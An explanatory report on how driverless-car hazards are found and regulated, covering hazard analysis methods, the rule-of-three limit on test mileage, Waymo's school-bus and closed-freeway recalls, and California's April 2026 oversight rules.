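| The software doesn't give it when the car needs it | The car stays in a fast lane and another driver hits it |
| The software gives it when it is dangerous | The car drags a person trapped underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | The car moves before a remote agent has seen the video |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stops halfway across a cycle lane |

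Finally, the analysts work out what could lead to each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent it. For example, a car's sensors may not cover the space beneath it, so they could require a car that has hit a person to stay still until someone confirms that nobody is underneath.

Anyone who has heard of the Cruise crash can easily fill in the second row. The method makes analysts consider when pulling over would be dangerous, but they still have to think of the trapped pedestrian themselves. It takes little effort and helps find hazards that a careful person could imagine, but it offers much less protection against hazards that such a person could not.

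The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the design can't cope with a situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. It sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Ordinary roadworks that the car has handled many times | A flooded lane, once engineers know the car may not stop |
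| Unknown | A strange vehicle that the car happens to handle well | A person trapped under the car, if no developer has considered it |

Developers try to reduce the number of situations in the right-hand column. They can redesign the car to cope with a known hazard or keep the car away from it. For unknown hazards, they use varied testing, simulation and monitoring on the road to try to find them before they hurt anyone. Nobody can count the unknown hazards that remain, but the best available clue is how often the fleet still runs into kinds of problems its engineers haven't seen before.

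### When a safety rule causes the harm

Adding a rule can create a new hazard. For example, shutting down in response to a fault may be safe for a stationary machine but is dangerous for a moving car. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. The California State Assembly attributes the crash to a diagnostic check that could treat a harmless rounding error as a sign that the car had the wrong location. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

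Rules can also come into conflict only after something else changes. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus now calculated that they might be in its way. They drove on to clear its path while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

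Both rules are reasonable, and the rule about priority vehicles had caused no known trouble of this kind before the update. Waymo's repair ranked staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of the way. Engineers could have ranked the two rules earlier if they had noticed the conflict, but the number of possible conflicts grows quickly as rules are added. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules, which form 105 pairs. Its engineers thought they would need roughly 200 rules for a whole state, which would form 19,900 pairs.

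### Why testing is not enough

A company might hope to find every serious hazard by driving far enough. A short calculation called the rule of three shows how far that would be. If an event happens at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is about e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5 per cent when r × N is about 3. So if a fleet drives N miles with no events, the upper limit on the rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is

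upper limit on the rate = 3 / N

By recent federal estimates, about 1.1 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travel. To show that its cars are no deadlier than that, a company would need

miles without a death = 3 / (1.1 / 100,000,000) = about 273 million

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, just short of the distance required even if they had caused no deaths. A single death would raise that distance to about 430 million miles. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so a fair test for city robotaxis would use a different rate, but the required distance would still be very large.

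The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). They therefore covered roughly 14 million miles with that version. If nobody had died, the upper limit on that version's death rate would have been about 21 per 100 million miles, nearly 20 times the national rate.

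Most of the software stays the same after an update, so engineers don't have to discard all their earlier evidence. But they have to show that it still applies, even to behavior the update doesn't seem to affect. The school-bus fault, for example, came from a change to the predictions, which may not have looked like a change to how the cars treat school buses. Engineers can rerun the same simulated situations after each release, but this can't show how the car would behave in a situation that nobody has recorded or imagined.

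### Did the school-bus repair work?

If testing can't find every hazard, safety depends heavily on how quickly people notice the remaining ones on the road. The school-bus fault did not cause a crash, so the usual crash reports would not have revealed it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's fleet has the August software |
| 22 September | First incident that Waymo later traced to the fault |
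| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a repair |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces a review of whether the repair was adequate |

Waymo found the 22 September incident by monitoring its own fleet and began installing the repair 44 days later. NHTSA opened its case after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus near children getting off. NHTSA had only that one incident on file, but inferred from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others. Police citations were further evidence, and Waymo has linked 12 of them to the fault.

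Waymo owns all the cars and can update them remotely, so it had finished the repair 15 days before it decided to call it a recall. Such a recall mainly creates a public record of the defect and the promised remedy, rather than taking dangerous cars off the road. Regulators can later check that record against what happens.

In this case the check took almost a year. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. Some may have had other causes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, and a change to the rule about priority vehicles would not have prevented that.

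Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but schools closed for the summer during that period, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation. NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed.

Austin's school district had asked Waymo simply to stop driving at the times when children usually travel to and from school. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district told Waymo that five of the 19 recorded violations came after a letter of 5 November in which the company had assured the district about software updates. Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old software. Stopping at those times would have protected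 children from the software fault, the remote agent's error and any cause that nobody had yet discovered. Austin would have lost Waymo's robotaxis for a few hours on school days. That seems a modest loss, and the limit could have ended once Waymo had shown that the repair worked.

### The closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures. On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee imposed new freeway restrictions the following day, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

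Waymo found that the cars had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, changed the priorities, made the cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks, and enabled remote agents to help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Eight more incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty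 Controlling Its Vehicles*).

The rule of three also shows why a few days without an incident are weak evidence that a repair worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is an average of one every 4.6 days. Even if the software change on 6 November had done nothing, there would have been about an even chance of three days without an incident. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving. It would have needed more than that because several cars sometimes entered the same closure, so the incidents were not independent.

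On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and found that earlier corrective measures had not solved the problem. By the time the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo had also stopped freeway trips in other states. California has no authority outside the state, so it was left to Waymo to decide whether to protect road workers in Phoenix or Miami.

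On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One, over closed freeway lanes, still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other followed a collision and concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had already installed the repair for this second recall by 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A cautious default would keep an instruction to stop in force until the officer clearly cancels it, even if the car can no longer see the officer.

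The company's internal committee was the fastest safeguard in these cases, and in May it restricted freeway driving within a day. But its cars were still using freeways on 9 November, up to 39 days after the first of the new incidents that autumn. The state acted two days later, exactly seven months after the first incident in Phoenix. No worker was hurt, partly because the cars can detect people and obstacles even when driving in the wrong lane, and perhaps partly by luck.

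The two withdrawals also differ in who decides when they end. In June, Waymo itself decided that its cars were ready to return. This time, Potter reports, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Outside approval makes sense after a failed repair, because otherwise the only judge of whether the cars are safe enough is the company that loses money while they are off the freeway.

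### California's rules of April 2026

The DMV could impose such a narrow ban because new rules allowed it. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the department could still only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. Cruise permanently lost its driverless permit after the October crash, amid claims that it had shown officials a video but paused it before the dragging began.

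The new rules that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 let it restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, road types, speed, hours or weather conditions, and require a person in the vehicle. A regulator that can remove cars from freeways without closing the whole service will probably act sooner, and on weaker evidence, than one that can only ban the service or make a request the company can refuse.

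Companies must also expand in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before the vehicles can enter commercial service. Heavy trucks, which the state previously excluded, need 500,000 miles in each phase.

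These distances are far too short to show that a vehicle rarely kills anyone. Even with no deaths in 50,000 miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be more than 5,000 times the national rate. The stages can still reveal common faults. A problem that occurs on average once in 10,000 miles has a better than 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles, while one that occurs once in a million miles has only about a 5 per cent chance.

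Emergency geofencing is the part of the rules that best suits unforeseen events. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. No other driverless car may enter until the closure ends. Officials can close an area without knowing how the software would handle a gas leak or a collapsed building. The measure could cause trouble if dozens of cars tried to leave by the same street that fire engines were using to arrive, so companies and fire departments ought to rehearse it.

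The rules also set standards for remote staff. Remote assistants need training, certification and a valid driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car and follow instructions from emergency crews. The DMV accepts foreign licences, according to the California State Assembly. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the same limits on working hours as drivers in the cab, but the rules set no such limits for remote drivers of cars.

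### What companies must report

Companies objected to several drafts, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains why it accepted many of their points. Truck companies argued that listing every route and local road they planned to use would be a burden, especially as they grew, and the department dropped the requirement. It also agreed that companies should describe how their evidence supports their safety case without having to submit all of it. In response to other objections, the DMV revised its draft rules on emergency geofencing, which went further than state law, and on the duties of remote staff, which departed from industry standards.

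The most important change concerns "disengagements", the occasions when a test driver or the company switches off the automated driving. California had required companies to report them for years. The industry argued that the count included many routine and precautionary interventions, and the DMV agreed that it was a poor measure of safety. The objection was reasonable, because a company could improve its figures by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over.

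Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded system prevents the automated driving system from working reliably. They must also report crashes, mileage, immobilised cars and, during testing, hard braking on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). These categories are clearer, but they cover problems that regulators already expect. The routine reports might not include a Waymo car that drives past a school bus or between two cones, because it has not crashed, braked hard or become stuck, and its software may be working as designed.

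Police in California can fill part of this gap by issuing a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The State Assembly gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for these notices, but the DMV did not adopt the process until 28 April. The DMV announced that some provisions would take effect later and gave no separate date for the notices. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may not find out if a company fails to pass one on. The rules also set no penalty for the traffic violation itself.

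California could close much of the gap by requiring companies to report any serious traffic violation that their own monitoring detects, even if no police officer saw it. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus incident three days before the first citation. But a company that must report everything it finds has a reason to look less carefully. US aviation has long faced the same problem, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA program can often avoid a penalty. A similar arrangement for driverless cars would have to protect companies that report a fault, but not if they then leave it uncorrected.
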